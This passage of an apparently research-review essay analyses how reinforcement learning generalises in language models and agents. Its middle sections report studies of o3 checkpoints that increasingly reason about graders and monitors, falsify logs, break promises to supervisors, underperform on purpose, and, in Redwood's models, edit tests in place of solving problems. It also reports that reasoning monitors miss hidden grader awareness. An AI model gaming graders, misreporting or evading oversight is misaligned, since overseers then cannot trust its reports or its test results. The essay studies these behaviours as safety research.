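| Response limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61 | 64.5 |
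| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 512 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 61 | 71 |
| Programming problems added to the mathematics | 61 | 59.5 |

The larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Adding a second subject did not raise the ceiling on mathematics performance. This is evidence against the idea that variety helps, but it is weak because it comes from only one pair of subjects.

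Changing the formula that turns advantages into updates also raised the ceiling. DAPO, an existing method, clips updates much as GRPO does. The newer CISPO keeps the tokens that DAPO would drop but limits their weight, and it reached a considerably higher ceiling in the first comparison of the two. Changing DAPO's clipping ratio changed its ceiling too. Clipping may matter for general strategies that start out rare, because it mainly holds back unusual choices. With a limit of 1.26 times the old probability, a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.26%, while a token above about 79% can never reach it.

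Other choices mostly affected speed. These included how to average the updates over tokens and problems, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long responses or cut them off. Continuing to generate rollouts while the model's weights were being updated also saved a lot of time, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this raised the ceiling too.

The distinction became less clear when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. Reversing any one choice mostly slowed training and left the ceiling about the same. For example, going back to DAPO's formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. So whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

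A higher performance ceiling does not necessarily mean the model has learned more general strategies. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling by nine points without changing the problems or the reward, probably because numerical errors had been hindering training. Better algorithms let a model learn more from its training tasks, but what it learns may be narrow or general.

### Forecasts outside the training subject

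Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to pass rates on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. A model that had learned hundreds of tricks, each for one type of problem in the collection, could have produced the same curve. The researchers also tested some models on AIME 2024 and on programming, where scores generally rose with compute. But in runs with smaller batches, scores on these outside tests stopped rising early while the pass rate on the held-out problems continued to improve, so the later gains did not carry over even to another mathematics test.

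Larger batches avoided this, possibly because each update then averages over more problems, so a change that helps with only one of them has less effect. This explanation would fit the argument for general patterns, but the researchers did not test it. They also noted that larger models, longer responses and fewer cut-off responses seemed to improve results on outside tests.

Cheng and colleagues also fitted S-curves and straight lines to their own runs' scores in other subjects. Both fit the early scores closely, with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts at nearly twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. They were also less accurate for individual tests than for the average score. A developer can therefore predict the effect of more compute fairly well in the trained subject, but less well in others.

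Training on harder problems can extend a model's range more predictably. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes RL on problems whose reasoning depth the researchers could set. Models trained on deeper problems handled a wider range of depths than those trained on shallow ones, which failed quickly as depth increased. The two models trained on the deepest problems, at depths 12 and 14, fell almost to chance at about three times their training depth, or around depth 42 for the second model.

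The models could have had a general procedure and still hit this limit. If a model uses the right procedure but gets each step right only 97% of the time, it will complete 14 steps without error in 65% of attempts and 42 steps in 28%. Practice on deeper problems may only have made each step more reliable.

### From hand-built contest strategies to o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares strategies that people designed with ones that a model learned. OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It started from the reasoning model o1, gave it further RL on difficult programming problems, and added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

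1. OpenAI split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. The system kept 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75% of the checks.
3. The system grouped programs that gave the same output on every input.
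4. It ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of quality with penalties for failed tests. The developers had tuned the weights on earlier contests.
5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written many good programs that the hand-built selection procedure failed to pick out. The procedure scored only 57 points more than random choice, while allowing 10,000 submissions per problem scored 206 more.

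OpenAI later tested o3, a model trained with much more RL, on the same problems. It collected 1,024 attempts at each whole problem, instead of 10,000 at each subtask, and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. Those 50 scored 395.64. The systems performed as follows on simulated contests from the website CodeForces.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
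| GPT-4o (no training in long reasoning) | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi without its selection procedure | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then ran both programs on small inputs and compared the answers. According to OpenAI, this strategy emerged from RL, and nobody had programmed it into the model. It serves some of the same purposes as o1-ioi's elaborate testing procedure. It is also quite general, since it works on any problem where a person or program can solve small cases by brute force.

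This is good evidence that RL can make a hand-built strategy unnecessary, but weaker evidence about where the learned strategy came from. Human contestants commonly check fast programs against slow ones, so o3's pretraining data probably included descriptions of the technique. OpenAI did not report how often the base model used it. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of more general training, because o3 had far more RL compute, and the version tested on the IOI problems had newer training data.

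Improvements on ordinary software work suggest that the gains extended beyond contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. None of them used a contest procedure on this benchmark. But OpenAI did not disclose the mix of RL tasks, so some of this improvement may have come from training directly on software work.

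Hand-built procedures remained useful after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at IOI 2025 by grouping and ranking programs that gpt-oss-120b wrote. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that combines fine-tuning, RL and repeated correction of its answers. RL improved the model's score on a single submission, but the model needed the correction procedure and 50 submissions to reach gold at IOI 2025. The paper notes that it is still hard to separate the contributions of each component in such systems.

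### Breadth in current systems

Current systems succeed at a much wider range of work than programming contests. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

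OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 are also broad. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve problems across mathematical subjects. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model had tackled about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

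These results are strong evidence that such models do more than retrieve stored answers. An unsolved problem has no answer to memorise, and a single prompt gives people little opportunity to steer the model through the solution. The model must have methods that work on many new problems. Some of those methods may still be specific to one branch of mathematics, and a large enough collection of them could produce an equally varied set of papers.

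It is much harder to say how much of this breadth came from RL. At least four other things could have contributed:

- **Pretraining.** The models had read about freelance work and most of published mathematics before RL began.
- **Model size.** Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model gained more from RL on the same problems.
- **Thinking time.** Most of the mathematical results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, Free Press Journal reports.
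- **Wider training data.** Developers may have added examples and environments that resemble the tested work. In that case the models could have learned each kind of work separately.

Separating these would require training copies of one base model with the same RL compute and the same limit on thinking time, but on different numbers of environments. Neither Anthropic's score nor OpenAI's manuscripts provide this comparison. The small experiments that vary environments and harnesses come closest.

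### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. It seemed strange to him that a model could do this and still score well on difficult tests.

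Sutskever offered two explanations. RL might make models too single-minded, or developers might be choosing RL environments with well-known tests in mind. The second would raise test scores without the same improvement in ordinary use, especially if models generalise poorly.

To illustrate this, Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought models resemble the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

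The analogy is persuasive about narrow training, but it isn't evidence against the claim about varied training, since that claim also implies that 10,000 hours of contest problems will produce a contest specialist. The second student is a harder case for the claim, because that student presumably had some general ability before practising. Sutskever called this ability the "it" factor and did not equate it with pretraining. If models lack it, training them in more environments may add skills without making them better at learning new ones.

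Sutskever also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. A few days later, he clarified on X that scaling would continue to bring improvements and that progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This narrows the objection to how efficiently and robustly models learn, so it is compatible with rapid progress on paid work and mathematics.

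### How much information a reward carries

The philosopher Toby Ord based a different objection on the amount of information in the training signal. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compared what a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, each token reveals at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict text well. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole rollout reveals at most one bit. If the chance of success is p, the expected information is

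$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides an average of one bit of information per rollout when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. The reward therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 bits per token for a rollout of a million.

Ord hypothesized that RL makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds little breadth. DeepMind's early Atari agents fit this pattern, since training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so models that improved in one subject used to improve in many others too. Ord expected this link to weaken as RL's share of training grew.

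Ord acknowledged that these figures are only upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

A shortage of information could even favour general patterns. Suppose a model already has 16 strategies and RL has to select the best one. Selecting one strategy for all environments takes 4 bits, while selecting one separately for each of 1,000 environments takes 4,000. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit per rollout, so with million-token rollouts the first selection needs at least 4 million tokens and the second at least 4 billion. If one strategy works everywhere, the general solution therefore takes far fewer tokens to learn.

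With shorter rollouts, the limit hardly matters. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts could provide up to 5.3 million bits from correctness alone, enough to specify many narrow rules. We therefore can't tell from the bit count whether RL learns something narrow or general.

### The cost of further RL

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated the returns to RL from charts OpenAI had published. On AIME, giving o1 100 times as much thinking compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying its RL compute by 100 raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking compute. A chart for o3 was consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

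Ord concluded that much of RL's benefit came from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Scaling up RL had seemed inexpensive only because RL started as a tiny share of training costs. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, increasing RL tenfold makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought leading developers were close to this point in October 2025.

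Ord connected these poor returns to how little information RL gains per token, but a constant inefficiency would not explain them. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would shift along the logarithmic axis without becoming flatter. A flatter curve requires RL to become less efficient as training continues, which could happen as developers move to longer tasks.

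Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL's gains come largely through longer reasoning, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart and there were few data points. It also points out that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used.

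Later models don't always need longer reasoning to do well. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Longer reasoning alone can't explain that improvement, though better pretraining or a larger model could.

### Wider environments and wider skill

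Another reply to both sceptics is that developers should widen the range of training environments. Epoch AI suggests that better and more diverse environments have probably improved the returns to RL since o3, and notes that much of the effort has gone into subjects beyond mathematics and coding. It doesn't measure how much diversity contributed. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel similarly suggested that if contest training doesn't teach good judgement about software, developers could add environments that do.

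Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was sceptical of teaching skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do would not need a separate environment for each skill. Patel also described the alternative, which is to find a training method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in others. DiscoRL, which searches for better learning rules, is one such attempt.

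More environments could widen a model's skills in two ways. Each could add its own skill, or training on many could strengthen strategies that also work in environments the model has never seen. Either could have raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, but only the second supports the claim that RL favours general strategies. The rise to 41.3% weighs against Sutskever's suggestion that high scores would not carry over to ordinary work, since the index uses projects that clients paid for. Ord predicted weak gains only on work that the training had left out, so testing this hypothesis about breadth would also require knowing which of those projects resembled the training environments.

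## Reasoning about the grader in frontier training runs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, read the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 at several points during RL. As training went on, o3 reasoned much more often about how something outside the task might score or monitor its work, although nobody had set out to train it to do so. This is the most direct observation so far of a general pattern growing unintentionally during large-scale RL. High scores on paid work or open mathematical problems are less direct evidence because they don't show which patterns a model used to get them.

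### Metagaming, reward-seeking and reward hacking

In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game's story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the scenario. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it wonders whether hidden tests will check the fix, but not if it fixes the bug because the user needs working software. Such reasoning counts as metagaming in training, testing or ordinary use, even if the model's guess about the scoring is wrong.

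Metagaming is a kind of reasoning and reward-seeking is a way of choosing actions, so a model can work out what its grader probably wants and then do something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking requires neither metagaming nor reward-seeking, since a model can learn a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader. During the o3 run, metagaming rose while successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare.

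### The o3 run before safety training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities-focused RL, before any safety or alignment training. They used an automated monitor to detect metagaming in the reasoning of successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Metagaming rose on hard engineering tasks, in games, and on alignment tests, which give a model a chance to deceive someone or break a rule.

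They also counted how often the model wrote that it was in an alignment test. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during RL that included no alignment environments. On the engineering tasks it stayed at zero, so the model had not started to call everything an alignment test. When researchers asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period, so the model probably became more likely to raise the question without getting better at answering it.

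A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention graders. But on Log Falsification, a test in which the model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The increase also depended on incentives. In a question-answering test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training. There was no such increase when they reversed the rule so that low scores blocked deployment. Both prompts described an evaluation, so a habit of commenting on evaluations would have grown in both versions.

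More metagaming did not necessarily mean worse behaviour. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it can falsify. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may help a model earn reward in many environments, so that RL with enough compute might "convergently select" for it in any sufficiently capable model. They report that it also increased in more recent runs. Their suggestion applies the general argument about selection to one pattern, and the growth of metagaming on tests unlike the training tasks fits it well. However, the growth could be a by-product. If RL strengthened the habit of checking a task's requirements, for example, the model might think more often about who enforces them,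 even if those thoughts earned no reward. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to suppress metagaming and see whether reward falls.

### What later training removed

The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities run with the released version of o3, which had received further training, including safety training. It shows the percentage of attempts that contained metagaming or a misaligned action.

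| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

After the later training, metagaming and misaligned actions both nearly disappeared on Log Falsification, but both increased on the test of deliberate underperformance. On Log Falsification, the training may have taught the model to be honest for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

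It is unsurprising that metagaming can survive alignment training, because a model that correctly guesses what an alignment environment rewards will behave well there, leaving no bad behaviour for training to correct. Reasoning about the reward process also increased when OpenAI gave further capabilities training to models that had already had safety training. This makes it less likely that the original increase was peculiar to one stage of one run, although nobody has studied the later increase in depth.

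Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

### Hints about reward in a toy environment

The alignment tests were so elaborate that researchers often couldn't tell what the model thought was happening. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler prompt, similar to the earlier request for a random odd number. The user asks for one kind of output, while a stray field indicates that another kind earns reward.

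The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, however the researchers worded the instructions. The model also followed the hint more often as training progressed when they named the field "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when they named the field "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the field's meaning and not just to a conspicuous number. By the end of the run, it could decode and follow a hint written in an obscure programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that this behaviour was unwanted or that a person would review it.

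People who discussed the results disagreed about the model's motivation. One argued that a coherent schemer (a model that earns reward now for the sake of a later goal) would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose its misalignment for very little gain. Another replied that the checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear aligned, so it had little reason to avoid exposure. The checkpoint's reasoning was also too convoluted to establish a motive. The experiment therefore shows that RL made the model more responsive to hints about reward, but leaves open whether reward was its final aim.

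Putting a hint in the prompt is also a limited way to measure reward-seeking. A capable model may suspect a test, or infer that the user included the hint because they want the model to follow it.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the hint in the prompt by changing what the model believed before the test began. Their method compares two copies of the same model:

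1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic graders reward one coding style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the graders might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. A second description swaps the two preferences.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. There are about 4,600 documents about the grader's preference and as many about the users'.
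3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
4. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses list comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the opposing authority, f a feature such as list comprehensions and ¬f its alternative, the measure is

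$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where R is the rate at which a copy uses feature f. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if the model followed the users, and zero if the documents made no difference.

The opposing authority is needed because a model's belief about one party can affect its beliefs about another. In an early experiment, the team took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, so it used list comprehensions. A model whose only goal is to help users might similarly infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Teaching it that users want the opposite rules out this inference.

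The team averaged differences in log-odds across tasks, rather than differences in percentages, because a habit already near 0% or 100% has little room to change in percentage terms. A rise from 50% to about 92% counts the same on the log-odds scale as a rise from 90% to 99%, because both multiply the odds by 11.

### The grader against other authorities

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They tested three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. For each choice of style and each of the six pairs of authorities, they fine-tuned two copies of every checkpoint with opposite sets of beliefs, making 36 copies per checkpoint. They gave the copies 14 kinds of coding task.

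On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three other authorities. Gaps between pairs without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some other tasks, including a set of programming exercises in a realistic agent environment.

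This comparison does not exclude every other explanation. The early checkpoint might already have leaned towards the grader and had no preference among the other authorities. In that case, if later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better, only the gaps involving the grader would grow. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the results.

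### Honesty that depends on the grader

The same method can test more serious choices than coding style. The team taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Both copies then took a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

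| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the fictional documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards completion changed little. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. The early checkpoint became much more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. On Log Falsification, beliefs about the grader also had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

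The researchers changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed too, which is stronger evidence that the belief affects behaviour than the model's reasoning alone could provide. The results also matter for alignment tests. A model may behave honestly in a test only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. If so, the test gives little assurance about how the model will behave when it expects no grader.

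### Checks on models with known training

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The team attributes this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but a bias in the method could produce the same result.

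The researchers also tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research. RL on coding tasks had taught these models to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions was 86 points in the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap was 15 points in the reward-hacking version and 2 in the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

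The gpt-oss-120b result is good evidence that RL can strengthen a motivation much broader than the trick it rewarded, because a narrow habit of editing tests would not make a model choose list comprehensions because a grader favors them. But the training was narrow, since every task was a coding task scored by unit tests. Evidently, such a motivation doesn't always need highly varied training to grow, at least when a model starts with some tendency towards it.

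The method measures the grader's influence only relative to another authority, so it can't measure the absolute level of reward-seeking. The team needed many attempts to find a fine-tuning recipe that worked, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs in complex environments. A gap near zero could therefore mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to affect it.

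### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides evidence from a second developer and from inside the network. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, and looked for signs that the model represented being graded. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so they checked it against a simpler measure based on the difference in activity between prompts that mention grading and prompts that don't. The two broadly agreed. The measurements came from a version of the model that differs from the released Mythos 5 in important ways.

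Grader awareness was concentrated in coding environments that Anthropic considered at high risk of "grader hacking", where a model might exploit another model that judges its work. According to Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in these environments contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model seemed to be exploiting it. Both kinds of awareness became more common during training, mainly in the high-risk environments. The model almost never expressed this awareness in words, and a monitor that read its reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the internal measure did. Counts based on written reasoning can therefore be far too low, which makes it hard to interpret both the rise in o3 and the later fall on Log Falsification.

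Anthropic also tested whether the pattern earns reward. While the model worked in high-risk environments, the researchers weakened its internal representation of being graded. The model then less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions, and its behaviour earned less reward. Awareness of the grader was evidently helping the model earn reward in these environments, as the argument about selection requires. However, the content of the model's solutions changed little, so the effect was mostly superficial.

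Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of real use within Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

Anthropic has reported related findings in other Claude models. About 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader (cited by Højmark and colleagues). In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more frequent statements in the model's outputs that it is being evaluated than in those of earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. These results come from different methods, so they can't be combined into a trend.

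### One broad motivation or many local ones

Grader awareness is concentrated in certain environments, which suggests a rival account. Jan Betley argues in *RL creates split personas* that RL teaches a model to adopt whichever set of values and beliefs earns reward in a given context. Suppose one environment rewards cheating. Training there makes the model somewhat more willing to cheat everywhere, and also more willing to cheat in similar situations. Training in other environments largely cancels the general increase but leaves part of the increase specific to those situations.

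If this is right, varied training can weaken a general pattern. The earlier calculation of shared practice assumed that updates in other environments strengthen the pattern, but if most of those environments penalise it, their updates weaken it instead, leaving only a habit that the model follows under certain conditions. Trying to please the grader may be penalised less often than cheating, because it can lead to honest work in one environment and cheating in another, and earn reward in both.

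Betley concedes that split personas do not explain why models write more about graders as RL progresses, and speculates that a model with a well-behaved character may find it easier to justify a bad action by claiming that the grader wants it. Betley puts the chance that this explains the observed behaviour at only about 30%. Another researcher pointed out in reply that reasoning about graders also appears when there is no bad behaviour to justify, and that Anthropic's experiment linked this reasoning to reward.

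The coding-style results also weigh against the idea that the grader is only an excuse. A model needs no excuse to use a list comprehension, but whether it used one depended on what it had learned about the grader. But all 14 kinds of task involved writing code, so the results do not rule out split personas. The model might respond to graders when it codes and hardly at all in conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

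### The untested role of variety

None of these studies varied the range of training environments. *Physics of RL* predicts that greater variety makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, and this prediction therefore remains untested in frontier runs. As the o3 run went on, the model received more RL and became more capable, and either could have contributed to the rise in metagaming and reward-seeking. The early checkpoint had already received some RL, and pretraining had probably exposed it to many descriptions of graders and benchmarks.

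The most detailed evidence also comes from a single OpenAI run. Anthropic's findings make it less likely that the trend is unique to that run, but they support only its direction, because the two developers measured different things.

The experiment suggested earlier for problem-solving, in which researchers train copies of one base model on different numbers of environments, could also test this prediction. They would keep the kinds of reward the same and measure each copy's grader gap on coding tasks and on tasks unlike any in training. A larger gap after more varied training would support the prediction. If the gap grew equally in every copy, the amount of RL or the way developers score the work would explain it better than variety.

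## Whether goals and dispositions spread as skills do

Researchers can rarely vary the tasks in a frontier training run, but they can easily vary them for small agents, whose goals are also easier to test. These experiments show that an agent can learn both a skill that works almost everywhere and a goal that its designers never intended.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In the CoinRun levels that Cobbe and colleagues used to measure generalisation, the coin was always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on similar levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

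An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In the replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the relocated coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training levels must be varied enough to teach a robust skill, since an agent that has memorised a few sequences of moves will fail in new levels. Second, a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, must coincide with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Varied training therefore does not by itself correct the goal, and it makes an agent with the wrong goal more effective.

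Correcting the goal required varying the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. Other proxies were harder to correct. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide even when the cheese was placed at varying positions near the corner, unless those positions covered quite a large region.

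When two goals fit the training rewards equally well, the network's biases determined which one it pursued. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

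### Predicting goals from a training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from the tasks it had trained on. They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small random mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then a second. Many mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes absent from training, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

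Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. Using these scores, they could predict which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue things and diamonds.

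Their prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object with features φ has the value v = φ·Sw, where the matrix S represents how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it confuses. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to pursue the object. Training on a goal moves its value towards a target, 1/τ, so that after a long stage without distractors

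$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Suppose the target is 2, all weights start at zero and the features don't interact. Training on red diamonds gives "red" and "diamond" a weight of 1 each. A red cross already has a value of 1, so training on red crosses only has to add 1 more, half to "red" and half to "cross". The final weights are 1.5 for "red", 1 for "diamond" and 0.5 for "cross". This agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded crosses. Brown and Young observed the same pattern in real agents, where a feature that both goals shared grew stronger and hindered the learning of the new one.

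The table compares their method with simpler versions. The error measures how far the predicted choices are from the real ones (the KL divergence), so lower is better.

| What the predictor uses | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All goals, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| All goals, with no confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
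| The last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Nothing (equal chances) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

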